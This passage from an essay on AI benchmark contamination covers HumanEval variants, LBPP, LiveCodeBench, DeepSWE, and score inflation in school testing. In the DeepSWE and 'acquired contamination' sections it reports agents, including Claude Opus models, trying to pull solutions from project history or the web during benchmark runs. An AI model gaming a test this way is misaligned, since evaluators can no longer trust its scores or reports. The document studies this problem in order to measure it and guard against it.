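where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. Suppose that 3 of 10 answers to a problem are correct. Pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ would give 0.83, which is an example of the bias they wanted to avoid. Most comparisons between models use pass@1, which is just the average share of answers that are correct.

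In 2021 Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval. GPT-J, an open model trained on general text and some code, had 11.4%, and GPT-3 had 0%. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a model at 69.5%, and by the middle of 2024 the best models were at about 90%, which left little room to tell them apart.

### How it became the standard proxy

HumanEval was easy to adopt because it is small, anyone can download it, and a computer can grade it in minutes. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) reports that every major announcement of a model with advanced coding skills in 2023 and 2024 gave a score on HumanEval, the similar benchmark MBPP, or both, and calls reporting these scores practically mandatory. Researchers still use HumanEval when they need fixed material. For example, *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity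 in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it instead of a collection of real conversations with programmers because its specifications and grading do not vary.

HumanEval was a distant proxy for most programming from the beginning. Each solution is one self-contained function, often only a few lines long, while most programming means changing a large body of existing code. Chen and colleagues also gave Codex descriptions made by chaining simple operations, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three, so a good score on short descriptions was a poor guide to performance on longer ones.

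Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to guard against leakage. Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten repositories contained solutions to problems from a single programming contest site. But a problem written by hand isn't necessarily new. Matton and colleagues cite an analysis that found 12.2% of HumanEval's items in The Pile, a training dataset from 2020. HumanEval came out the following year, so these matches were presumably existing code that solved the same simple problems.

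Once HumanEval was published, its problems had many more chances to end up in models' training data. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for each HumanEval prompt and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. They also gave a commercial model partial prompts that were deliberately too vague to determine an answer, and it returned the official HumanEval solution exactly. Exposure still varies widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports HumanEval leakage rates from 6.7% to 96.3%.

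### Turning problems into templates

Bradbury and More propose replacing each fixed problem with a template that can produce many problems. A template is the original text with slots in place of some details. The benchmark's builders list the possible values for each slot, choose which combinations to use, and write a new problem and new unit tests for each combination. One new problem from every template makes a complete variant set, and a fresh set can replace one that has leaked.

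Bradbury and More require problems from the same template to differ enough that having seen one helps little with another, but to be similar enough that swapping one for another doesn't affect the score. Meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other, because a change large enough to make a memorized answer useless can easily change the difficulty too.

They choose the combinations using combinatorial test design, a method from software testing. A program with many settings has too many combinations to test, so testers often pick a small number in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. This pairwise coverage exposes faults that depend on one or two settings, but it can miss a fault that needs three. In 2012, Bradbury and other colleagues worked on a similar approach for benchmarks of tools that detect concurrency bugs.

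Bradbury and More's example is the close-numbers problem described above. Its template has three slots with three possible values each, which makes 27 combinations. The values in this table are invented to show how nine combinations can be enough. Rows show the things to compare, columns show the condition, and cells show what the function must return.

| | Closer than the threshold | Farther apart than the threshold | Exactly the threshold apart |
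|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Whether such a pair exists | How many such pairs exist | The first such pair |
| Lengths of words | How many such pairs exist | The first such pair | Whether such a pair exists |
| Dates | The first such pair | Whether such a pair exists | How many such pairs exist |

Every row meets every column once, and each of the three outputs appears once in every row and once in every column, so every pair of values is present. Covering them all takes at least nine problems, because there are 27 pairs, nine for each pair of slots, and each problem contains only three.

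Pairwise coverage makes the variants diverse and keeps any one value from dominating, but it doesn't make them equally hard. In the invented table, a programmer can find out whether any two dates are farther apart than the threshold by subtracting the earliest from the latest. Counting close pairs is more error-prone. For example, the official solution to HumanEval/0 compares every pair twice, once in each order, which is harmless when the answer is "True" or "False" but would double a count.

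A model that had stored the official solution and adapted it carelessly would fail the counting variant, but a model that had never seen HumanEval might also fail it through an ordinary mistake. If a variant only changed "closer" to "farther apart", a model could adapt the stored solution by changing "<" to ">", and it would keep nearly all of its advantage. The size of the gap therefore depends on which variants the builders chose, even when the amount of leakage stays the same.

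### The experiment

Bradbury and More sampled 10 of HumanEval's 164 problems, made templates from them and built five variant sets. They tested four models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and scored each by the share of unit tests its code passed, averaged over five runs. Every model averaged lower on the variants than on HumanEval, with gaps ranging from 4.75 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 13.75 for Llama 3.1.

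Unlike pass@1, this score gives credit for code that passes only some of the tests, so Bradbury and More's figures can't be compared directly with published HumanEval scores. In the close-numbers problem, for example, a function that always answers "True" gets credit for every test whose correct answer is "True". Chen and colleagues chose not to use the share of tests passed when they evaluated Codex on another benchmark, and noted that the original users of that measure had reported it only to reduce variance when scores were very low.

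Ten problems is also a very small sample. If all problems count equally, going from passing every test to failing every test on one problem lowers a model's score by 10 points. The largest reported drop is equivalent to less than one and a half problems.

Scores varied more across the five HumanEval_T sets than they fell, on average, from HumanEval. Claude 3.5 scored 72.2 on one set and 95.8 on another, a difference of 23.6 points. GPT-3.5 scored higher on two of the five sets than on HumanEval, so an evaluator who built only one set would have had a two in five chance of reporting an improvement for that model.

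Some of the summary figures are inconsistent. For Llama 3.1, Bradbury and More state a standard deviation of 1.8 across the variant sets, but the five scores in their table give about 5.9, so the sets were far less interchangeable for that model than the stated figure implies. GPT-3.5's average on the variants is 76.7 in their table and 75.25 in their text, while the five scores average 75.9. The two published averages differ by 1.45 points, almost a third of that model's reported drop.

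### Did leakage cause the drop?

The case for leakage is strongest for Llama 3.1. Its drop of 13.75 points is more than twice the recalculated standard deviation, so an unlucky choice among these five sets probably doesn't explain it. Leakage also had many opportunities to occur, because there were many copies of HumanEval on GitHub. All four models' scores dropped, as leakage would predict.

However, all four scores would also have dropped if the variants were harder. Ruling this out would require giving both versions to test-takers who had not seen the original, such as programmers unfamiliar with HumanEval or a reference model, one known not to have been trained on it. Bradbury and More tested neither. If such test-takers also scored about 10 points lower on the variants, most of the drops would no longer be evidence of leakage, and GPT-3.5 would have done better than expected.

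Averaging over five runs should remove much of the randomness in a model's answers, so a difference of 23.6 points between sets probably reflects the problems themselves. Some sets may have been harder, which would violate the requirement that they be interchangeable. Or some may have been closer to the originals and so let the model reuse more of what it had memorized, which would violate the requirement that they differ enough.

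The choice of combinations doesn't resolve the question either, because five variants of the close-numbers template can cover at most 15 of the 27 pairs of values. For that problem at least, the experiment lacked the balance that pairwise coverage is meant to provide.

Bradbury and More say that their results are not conclusive. The experiment is better read as a demonstration that the method is feasible than as a measurement of leakage. A version with all 164 problems would have been a much better test, but none appears to have been published.

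### Other altered versions of HumanEval

Other researchers have altered HumanEval, with changes ranging from a single typo to entirely new problems. Their results are easier to interpret when grouped by how much of each problem changed.

HumanEval+ keeps HumanEval's problems and, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), adds about 764 tests to each. A lower score on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval means that some code that passed the original tests was wrong. The drop is not evidence of leakage, because a model can write such code whether or not it has seen the benchmark.

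Changing only the wording of a prompt can raise or lower a model's score. In *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered HumanEval prompts in ten ways, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and added or removed examples. They tested five small models on the resulting 12,834 prompts, using the original unit tests. Typos in variable names sometimes improved a model's results. In one case, adding the words "avoid the empty string" to a description raised the number of correct answers from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Their summary measure averages the size of the score changes and ignores their direction, so it shows how sensitive a model is to wording but not whether its original score was too high.

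A change that leaves the task intact can also lower scores drastically without leakage. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022), researchers placed an irrelevant function before each HumanEval prompt. When that function contained only a line signaling that it was unfinished, Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to 2.4%. It fell because Codex copied the line, which appeared in 91.7% of its answers.

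Less extreme alterations can make a prompt worse too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that people who knew Python rated prompts from ReCode, a collection of altered HumanEval and MBPP prompts, for naturalness. The altered prompts were rated 14% lower on average, mainly because of typos and odd capitalization. A model could do worse on such text for the same reason a person would. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own tests of code models, since sensitivity to altered inputs can't definitively prove memorization when the training data is unknown.

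Scores fall more consistently when the problem itself changes. *PPM* (2024) describes an automatic method for altering what a problem asks for, and the new problems lowered pass@k in every setting tested. Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, used a language model to rewrite existing problems into several new types and tested 51 models. Scores were on average 39.4% lower than on HumanEval, with drops from 19.6% to 47.7%, and the ranking of the models changed considerably. But one of the new types was made harder on purpose, so the average drop can't be used to estimate leakage.

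The method closest in aim to HumanEval_T is DyCodeEval, from *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025). It uses language models to put a problem into a new setting while keeping the algorithm's complexity the same. Its developers conclude that existing benchmarks give inflated scores. They also found that some of the new problems contained enough extra information that it could confuse a reader, so problems with the same algorithmic complexity were not always equally difficult.

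Matton and colleagues departed furthest from HumanEval. They paid people with experience in programming contests to write new problems in its style and rejected about a third of the suggestions. The remaining 161 problems make up Less Basic Python Problems, or LBPP. The writers had to find problems that a strong model could not solve, so lower scores were to some extent guaranteed, and the changes in rank are more interesting. These are six of the 28 models tested.

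| Model | HumanEval, pass@1 (%) | LBPP, pass@1 (%) | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 92 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 63 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 64 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 82 | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77 | 34 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 74 | 42 | 11 | 7 |

Mistral Large and GPT-4o were two points apart on HumanEval and 13 points apart on LBPP. A harder test doesn't by itself change the order of models, so this is some evidence that HumanEval overstated certain models' ability. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the two benchmarks test somewhat different skills and HumanEval compresses the differences among models near the top. Overall, the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. Matton and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Riddell and colleagues that rankings stayed the same after the effect of contaminated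 items was removed.

Another of their results is better evidence, because it compares a model with itself. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on data that included a popular set of 110,000 programming queries written by language models. Many of these queries ask for the same thing as a HumanEval problem in other words. The model's score rose by 9% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP, but did not change on LBPP. Something in the data helped with HumanEval without helping on new problems. LBPP is much harder, so a real improvement on easy problems might not have raised its score, but MBPP is easier than LBPP and its score hardly rose either.

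Most of these studies find that a single HumanEval score is less stable than its decimal places suggest, and that models with almost the same score can get noticeably different scores on other problems. The studies disagree on how much of a typical score comes from leakage, which most of them were not designed to measure.

Exposure to HumanEval may also carry over to versions derived from it. *Towards the Generalizability of Leveraging ChatGPT in APR via Self-enhancing* (2026) examines HumanEval-Java, a program-repair benchmark made by translating HumanEval into Java. ChatGPT's perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts more easily, was very low for HumanEval-Java and equally low for HumanEval. Training on HumanEval could explain this, although short, simple functions are also easy to predict. If training is the cause, translating a problem does not make it new to a model, and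 filling the slots of a template may not always do so either.

### How the two cases differ

A thermometer can expose errors in temperatures estimated from tree rings because drought, aging and insects do not affect it. HumanEval_T is less independent because it is derived from HumanEval, the proxy it is supposed to check. It keeps HumanEval's kind of task, short English descriptions and way of grading, so errors from any of these largely cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other.

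An early result shows how large such a shared error could be. Chen and colleagues trained a second version of Codex on about 50,000 additional problems formatted like HumanEval's, and pass@1 rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. They did this openly, to adapt the model to the kind of task they were testing. The second model was better at writing short functions from descriptions, but the score would have overstated its improvement at programming in general. A variant set would probably have shown little or no gap, as with other benchmark-specific tuning. LBPP shares this weakness with HumanEval_T because its problems are new but have the same form.

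The tree-ring researchers also had data from the decades before 1960, when the two instruments agreed, so the later gap was evidence of a change. Bradbury and More had no earlier period of agreement, so their gap could have existed from the start because one version was harder than the other.

Evaluators can write new variants of a benchmark whenever they like and give them to the same model, or to an old model that has been kept unchanged, whereas nobody can regrow the trees of 1980 under different conditions. A model trained before July 2021 could serve as a baseline, as the years before 1960 do for tree rings, because its scores on the two versions would show how much harder the variants are. GPT-J is old enough, but with a pass@1 of 11.4% it would be expected to solve only about one of ten problems in either version, too few to reveal a difference of 5 or even 15 points.

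## Choosing what the second instrument must not share with the proxy

HumanEval_T shares so much with HumanEval that the only failure it can expose is memorized answers to particular problems. To choose a better instrument, evaluators can write down what they want to measure, list the ways the proxy could mismeasure it, and look for an instrument that would not share those errors.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model can repair its software, but has only the model's HumanEval score. The model may have memorized the solutions, its developers may have tuned it to short functions, the unit tests may accept faulty code, and skill at short functions may not carry over to a large program. Asking engineers to judge the model's repairs to the company's own code addresses all four problems, but costs much more per item than an automatic test.

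### Writing down the target

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) gives a precise way to describe the first two steps. It treats a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning everything that affects the score or matters to the conclusion people draw from it. Each element has a test weight, λᵢ, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes, and an inference weight, wᵢ, which is how much the element matters to the target.

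If both the score and the target are weighted sums, which is a simplification, then

inflation = Σ(λᵢ − wᵢ)Δπᵢ

where Δπᵢ is the change in performance on element i. Inflation is the part of a rise in scores that improvement in the target does not justify. A second test with weights μᵢ shows a gap of Σ(λᵢ − μᵢ)Δπᵢ, so the gap equals the inflation if μᵢ equals wᵢ for every element.

In this invented example, algebra, geometry and statistics matter equally, but the official test leaves out statistics. Teachers therefore shift lesson time from statistics to algebra and geometry. Performance rises by 10 points each in algebra and geometry, and falls by 20 points in statistics.

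| Test | Weights (algebra, geometry, statistics) | Change in score | Gap from official test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | ½, ½, 0 | +10 | – |
| New questions on the same topics | ½, ½, 0 | +10 | 0 |
| Broad test, weighted like the target | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 10 |
| Test that is half statistics | ¼, ¼, ½ | −5 | 15 |

New questions on the same topics don't reveal the problem at all, even if all of them are secret, and the test that is half statistics makes the problem look larger than it is.

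Koretz and Béguin call this kind of shift in teaching reallocation. They distinguish it from coaching, which exploits details of the test that don't matter to the target. For example, a test-preparation book for Massachusetts pupils advised memorizing the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers. A pupil who does so can answer the usual questions without understanding the theorem.

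Inference weights are usually vague, as Koretz and Béguin acknowledge, so nobody can calculate inflation this way in practice. But even a rough list helps identify topics the test omits and recurring features of the test that a pupil or a model could exploit.

### Five routes for contamination

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination in language models into five types by which countermeasures each defeats. They argue that a held-out test set stops only one of the five.

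In *direct* contamination, the test items themselves enter the training data, word for word, paraphrased or translated. If the test's builders had kept the items private, the model could not have learned from them.

Even a private test set can have *derivative* contamination, which occurs when the model has learned from the items' source material. For example, a model that has never seen a private set of genetics questions may still remember the published case reports they are based on. Test builders can reduce this contamination by using unpublished sources or by writing questions that require combining several sources.

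*Temporal* contamination affects questions whose answers have since become known. For example, a test might require a model to identify the gene that causes a disease using only evidence from before that link was discovered. A model trained after the discovery may reproduce the answer from its training text. Testers can avoid this by using questions whose answers were still unknown at the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

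In *distributional* contamination, the item is new but its structure is familiar. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which models did well on new word problems but often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. They recommend choosing such changes before scoring, then reporting results with and without them. Whether familiarity is a fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure skill at writing routine functions, a model that recognizes a routine type of function and writes it correctly has that skill.

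*Acquired* contamination happens during the test. An agent (a model that can run commands and use other tools) may find the answer in a project's version history or on the web. Using secret or recent test items doesn't prevent this if the agent can reach their solutions. For every run, evaluators have to isolate the agent and read the record of what it did.

The claim about held-out sets follows mostly from how Angulo and colleagues define the types, and it does not indicate how much each type raises real scores. The scheme is also hard to apply, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measuring tool. When two outside coders used it to judge what published evaluations disclosed, their median agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

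### Rewordings, templates and new items in the old style

Rewording the existing items is the easiest option and the least independent. It can reveal that a model recalls exact wording, and the main work is checking that each item still means the same thing. But Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test items raised a fairly small model's scores to the level of GPT-4. If answers carry over that easily between wordings, a small drop after rewording is weak evidence that the original score was sound.

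Questions generated from templates reduce the benefit of a memorized answer further, but someone has to write the templates and graders and check the difficulty, and the questions still share a structure. Koretz and Béguin describe a study of new mathematics questions for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. Questions that copied both the content and the style of an existing question were generally easier than those that shared only its mathematics. A score gap measured with close copies may therefore understate how much a score depends on familiar style.

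A further step is to write entirely new items to the original recipe, as LBPP does for HumanEval. This keeps leaked items out of the test, unless the writers unknowingly reproduce old ones. It requires paid writers and reviewers, and does not detect tuning to the recipe.

### Items published after the cutoff

Evaluators can avoid writing many of the test problems themselves by collecting ones that other people published after a model's training cutoff. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) contains 612 problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and August 2024. Each problem has a contest date, so evaluators can score a model separately on problems from before and after its cutoff.

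Several models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after a certain date. The drop came after August 2023 for a DeepSeek model released that September, and around October or November 2023 for GPT-4o, whose stated training cutoff was November. Jain and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the older problems were probably in the models' training data.

Later problems may also be harder, because contest organizers do not promise constant difficulty. Jain and colleagues use the contest sites' difficulty ratings to exclude very hard problems and sort the rest into easy, medium and hard, but difficulty can still vary within a category. They also adjust the difficulty settings between updates, which could change the mix of problems. Each two-month window has only about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points.

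The timing of the drops is the best evidence against this explanation. If the problems had become harder in September 2023, GPT-4o's score should have dropped then too, not only in the autumn. A control model would make the comparison more exact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model falls from 50% to 30% at its cutoff, while a model trained before either set of problems existed falls from 40% to 35%. About 5 points of the first model's drop would then reflect harder problems, and about 15 would need another explanation. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points. Contestants' success rates could also serve as a control, since thousands of people attempted the problems when they were new.

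Some models did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench, a gap that a split by date cannot show. Most of these were fine-tuned versions of openly available models. Jain and colleagues take the gap as a sign of overfitting to HumanEval, but contest problems demand somewhat different skills, so some of it may reflect a real difference in ability.

A program can do most of the collecting of dated problems, but the problems expire, because a problem from March is of no use for testing a model whose training data runs to June. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, therefore accepted only contest problems from at least 30 days after January 31, 2026, the latest cutoff among the models in the study. Arjmandi also checked which model the provider was actually serving, since the provider could silently substitute one with a later cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff can't replace checking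 the documentation, since one DeepSeek model gave three different dates in different checks.

### Original tasks without a public solution

Recent test problems can still follow an old pattern, and a task based on a recent fix to public software has a public answer. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the training-data company Datacurve, largely avoids both weaknesses by using original tasks. It contains 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects in five programming languages.

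According to *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), software engineers write Datacurve's tasks on a competitive platform. Many of them maintain the projects they write tasks for or are among the main contributors, so they can propose changes that the project might plausibly want. Each project must have more than 500 GitHub stars, active contributors and a real use that experts have confirmed. Most projects supply only one task, which limits the advantage of knowing a few projects well.

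The prompts average about 2,200 characters, and the reference solutions average 668 lines of code. An agent has to explore the project and decide what to change, as an engineer would. The graders test the finished program's behavior and do not require it to match the author's internal design. When a benchmark instead takes its tests from a change developers have already made, those tests may reject correct work because it lacks a helper function with a particular name.

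According to Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, nobody had added the solutions to the projects, and agents work without internet access. Version 1.1 of DeepSWE also removes all project history except the starting point. Shi reports that in trials that included SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made from existing public changes, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a solution from the project's history 25% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 18% of the time. These figures do not show how many attempts succeeded.

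Shi says DeepSWE underrepresents finding bugs and reorganizing existing code, both of which take up much of an engineer's time. The models may know its 91 projects from training, and some prompts hint at a method. The claims that it grades more accurately than SWE-bench Pro come from Datacurve itself.

DeepSWE's protection against leakage is also temporary. Harbor, a framework for running such tests, lists a public DeepSWE package that includes the graders and a reference solution for every task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page lists an open license and the availability of item-level results. Agents do not receive the solutions during a run, but developers could include them in a later model's training data. DeepSWE is therefore strong evidence about models trained before its release, but it needs the same date checks as contest problems when used on later models.

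Private code provides longer protection if its owners never release it. Arjmandi drew 179 tasks from four private codebases. On review, 51 prompts needed correction, and about 30 tasks still required exact internal names, which made them harder for reasons unrelated to skill. Outsiders cannot inspect private tasks to find such flaws.

### A different method

Expert judgment and field outcomes are the most independent options because they replace the task format and the grader as well as the items. Experienced programmers could review a model's work without knowing which model produced it or how that model scored on benchmarks. A company could record how many of the model's changes its engineers accept and how many need repair within six months. Either method can reveal that a model was tuned to a benchmark's style, that the benchmark's grader is weak, or that the model's skills do not carry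 over to real work.

Reviews and field outcomes have different weaknesses. Reviewers can prefer tidy code that does not work, and they disagree with each other. Field outcomes depend on which jobs people give the model and how much they help it. Both methods cost far more per result than an automatic test, and field outcomes can take months. Goodhart's law also applies to reviews once developers train models to please the reviewers.

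### A school district that changed tests

The fullest precedent for comparing several of these options comes from American schools, where officials have judged teachers and districts by test scores for decades. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) gave additional tests to third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district had used one commercial test, Test C, until 1986 and switched to another, Test B, in 1987.

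The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is typical of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade and a difference of 0.1 represents one academic month. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986 and 3.7 on the new Test B a year later. By 1990 the median score on Test B had risen to 4.3. From the official results alone, the district would have appeared to have recovered.

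In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 level on the same test. Publishers calculate grade equivalents from a national sample, and Test C's sample was seven years older than Test B's. Adjusted to newer norms, the Test C median was 3.7, six months below Test B.

The researchers also compared individual pupils' scores on Test B with their scores on three other tests.

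| Second test | What it shared with Test B | Gap in mathematics | Gap in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel form of Test B | Content and format | 0 percentile points, 1 month | 2 percentile points, 1 month |
| Test C | Multiple-choice format | 16 percentile points, 7 months | 4 percentile points, 0 months |
| Specially written alternate test | Intended content | 15 percentile points, 7 months | 7 percentile points, 3 months |

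The parallel form had new questions in the same style and showed almost no gap. An evaluator using only that form would have concluded that the scores were sound. The form also served as a control for effort. Pupils had no reason to try hard on any of the researchers' tests, but they did about as well on the parallel form as on the official one, so low effort probably does not explain the larger gaps. The control is imperfect because practice could have hidden a loss of effort, and because the roughly 135 pupils who took the parallel form scored better than the district as a whole.

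The alternate test included open-ended questions, which are harder for everyone. To measure how much harder, the researchers also gave it in two other districts that did not use Test B for high-stakes testing, and adjusted the scores accordingly. A reference model serves the same purpose for a benchmark variant.

### Were the two tests measuring different things?

Scores on Test C fell between 1986 and 1990 although its content stayed the same, so differences in content between Test B and Test C do not fully explain the fall. Such differences could explain why pupils did worse on Test C than on Test B in any single year, since the district may have stopped teaching some of what Test C covers. The mix of pupils also changed too little to account for the fall, as the schools' average minority enrollment hardly moved.

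The fall still has two plausible explanations. Teachers may have prepared pupils for Test C in 1986, in which case the earlier score was inflated too. Or they may have moved time from topics on Test C to equally valuable topics on Test B. In the notation above, the gap between the tests measures inflation only if Test C's weights match the target's. The alternate test helps because it was designed to match Test B and the district's own curriculum, and it produced nearly the same gap in mathematics.

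Readers cannot check the match in content because the researchers promised not to identify the district or the tests. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects to that secrecy, but the researchers had a practical reason for it. Another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognized.

### State scores and the national test

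Later researchers used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a public test that the federal government gives to samples of pupils across the country. Schools rarely prepare for it. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) summarizes studies in several places, including Kentucky and Texas, that found gains on high-stakes tests two to six times as large as gains on NAEP. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, while NAEP scores did not rise.

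Comparing gains rather than levels removes any constant difference in difficulty between the tests, but not the effect of a change in what schools teach. In New York, early gains on the state's eighth-grade mathematics test were nearly seven times those on NAEP, but the state's curriculum standards were much narrower than NAEP's, so some of the difference could reflect topics the state had chosen to leave out. Whether that part counts as inflation depends on whether the target is mathematics in general or the state's curriculum.

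A proxy's good record when stakes are low is weak evidence that it will stay accurate when they rise. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses the argument that validity evidence from low-stakes testing is inadequate to justify using a test for accountability. Low-stakes testing lacks the pressure that later distorts the scores.

### Audit items inside the official test

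NAEP covers only three grades and isn't given every year, its scores are on a different scale, and pupils know that it has no consequences for them. For these reasons, Koretz and Béguin proposed putting unfamiliar audit items into the official test. Pupils would then answer the audit items and the regular items on the same day and with the same motivation. Content audit items cover important topics that the test usually omits. Style audit items present a usual topic in an unfamiliar form, such as a Pythagorean problem without a whole-number answer.

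Koretz, Jennings and their co-authors tried this in New York's mathematics tests. They tested whether the gap between scores on ordinary and audit items was larger for pupils whose teachers had the most reason to coach them, especially pupils who had scored just below the passing mark a year earlier. A gap alone would prove little, because the audit items might be harder. The gap was larger for these pupils in many trials, but a number of others showed no such difference. Most trials had few audit items or few pupils, so these null results are not strong evidence against the method.

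Briggs (2010) preferred experiments to audit items in *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. An experiment could separate coaching from difficulty more cleanly, for example by attaching consequences to scores in randomly chosen schools, but few education departments would agree to that. Audit items are easier to introduce, but they have not been widely adopted either. Nonpartisan Education Review quotes Koretz in 2020 as saying that such redesigns "have not affected practice".

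### Matching the instrument to the suspected failure

The order from rewording to expert judgment is only a rough guide, because an instrument can avoid one failure and still be fully exposed to another. A contest problem published after a model was trained cannot have leaked into its training data, but it won't reveal whether the model was tuned to contest problems in general. The table lists instruments to choose for the failures discussed so far.

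| Suspected failure | Instrument likely to expose it | Instrument likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Model has stored the test items | New items, or items published after its cutoff | Light rewordings |
| Model knows the source documents | Items based on unpublished material | Private items based on the same documents |
| Model already knows the outcome | Questions still unresolved at its cutoff | New questions about past events |
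| Task structure is familiar | Tasks with a different structure | Recent items that follow the old pattern |
| Developers tuned the model to the benchmark's style | Original project tasks or blind expert review | Template instances and parallel forms |
| Agent finds answers during the test | The same tasks in an isolated environment, with a review of its actions | New tasks with solutions within reach |
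| Grader accepts faulty work | Stricter tests or expert review | New items with an equally weak grader |
| Teachers neglect untested topics | A broad test or content audit items | A parallel form |
| Teachers coach pupils on the test's habits | Style audit items or a different format | New questions with the same habits |
| Good scores do not carry over to real work | Field outcomes | Any test in the original format |

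## Writing variants that are as hard as the original

A gap between a model's scores on a benchmark and on its variants is evidence of drift only if a test-taker who had never seen the original would score the same on both versions on average. Such versions are called parallel forms. Bradbury and More did not check whether HumanEval_T and HumanEval are parallel forms.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the gap into three parts. Let S be a model's score on the original test and S′ its score on the new one. Let D be the score it would get on an endless supply of fresh items made the way the original's builders made theirs, and D′ the same for the new test. Then

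S − S′ = (S − D) + (D − D′) + (D′ − S′)

The first part is the model's gain from exposure to the original items, plus any luck in which items the original contained. The last part is luck in the draw of the new items, and it shrinks as the new set grows. The middle part, D − D′, is the difference in difficulty. Adding more items does not reduce it, so the variant writers have to keep it small.

### Following the original recipe

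The first step is to find out who wrote the original items, what sources and instructions they used, and which candidates they discarded. Sometimes this process can't be repeated. TruthfulQA is a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its builders tried many of the questions on a version of GPT-3 and dropped the ones it answered correctly. That version was no longer available when Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote a counterpart for *Benchmark Inflation*, so they based their questions only on those that had not gone through the filter.

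Under their guide, each writer should be able to say in one sentence what the benchmark measures, and name at least three broad patterns in its items and three small ones, before starting. In TruthfulQA, for example, the topics skew toward Western countries, many questions begin with "What happens if", and the option "I have no comment" is almost always correct when it appears. Writers should reproduce the kinds of mistakes found in the original and avoid anything that happened or became known after its release. For each new item, they pick an original item at random, write a similar one on a related topic, and do not use that original again.

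Writers should not see how the suspect models do on their drafts. If they keep the drafts that a model fails, as LBPP's writers had to, that model will score lower on the finished set even if it never saw the original test.

The next step is to match the variants to the originals on measurable features, such as the number of solution steps, the size of the numbers and, for multiple-choice questions, the number of options. Matching these features does not guarantee equal difficulty, so the variants also need a trial on test-takers who have not been exposed to the originals.

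That trial should include both people and a reference model, because what is hard for one may not be hard for the other. Recht and colleagues rebuilt part of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and every model they tested scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new images. People did about equally well on the old and new images that were hardest for the models, so a trial on people alone would have missed the problem.

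A reference model helps only if it can solve a fair share of the items. Haimes and colleagues compare a weak model to an elementary-school pupil who takes two mathematics tests, one covering every school grade and the other covering the lower grades plus university material. The pupil will score about the same on both because they can't solve anything above a certain level. To help old models solve more items, the researchers put sample questions in the prompt and let the models choose several answers.

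If the trial shows a mismatch in difficulty, the evaluators can discard items or weight them differently. Suppose half of the original's items are easy, but only 30% of the variants are. A model that gets 90% of the easy variants and 60% of the hard ones right scores 69% overall. Giving the two groups equal weight, as in the original, raises the score to 75%, so the mix of items accounts for six points of the gap between the model's scores on the original and the variants.

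### GSM1k

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Each takes a few steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a counterpart called GSM1k, which the data company Scale AI commissioned to find out how much of models' success on GSM8K came from exposure to it.

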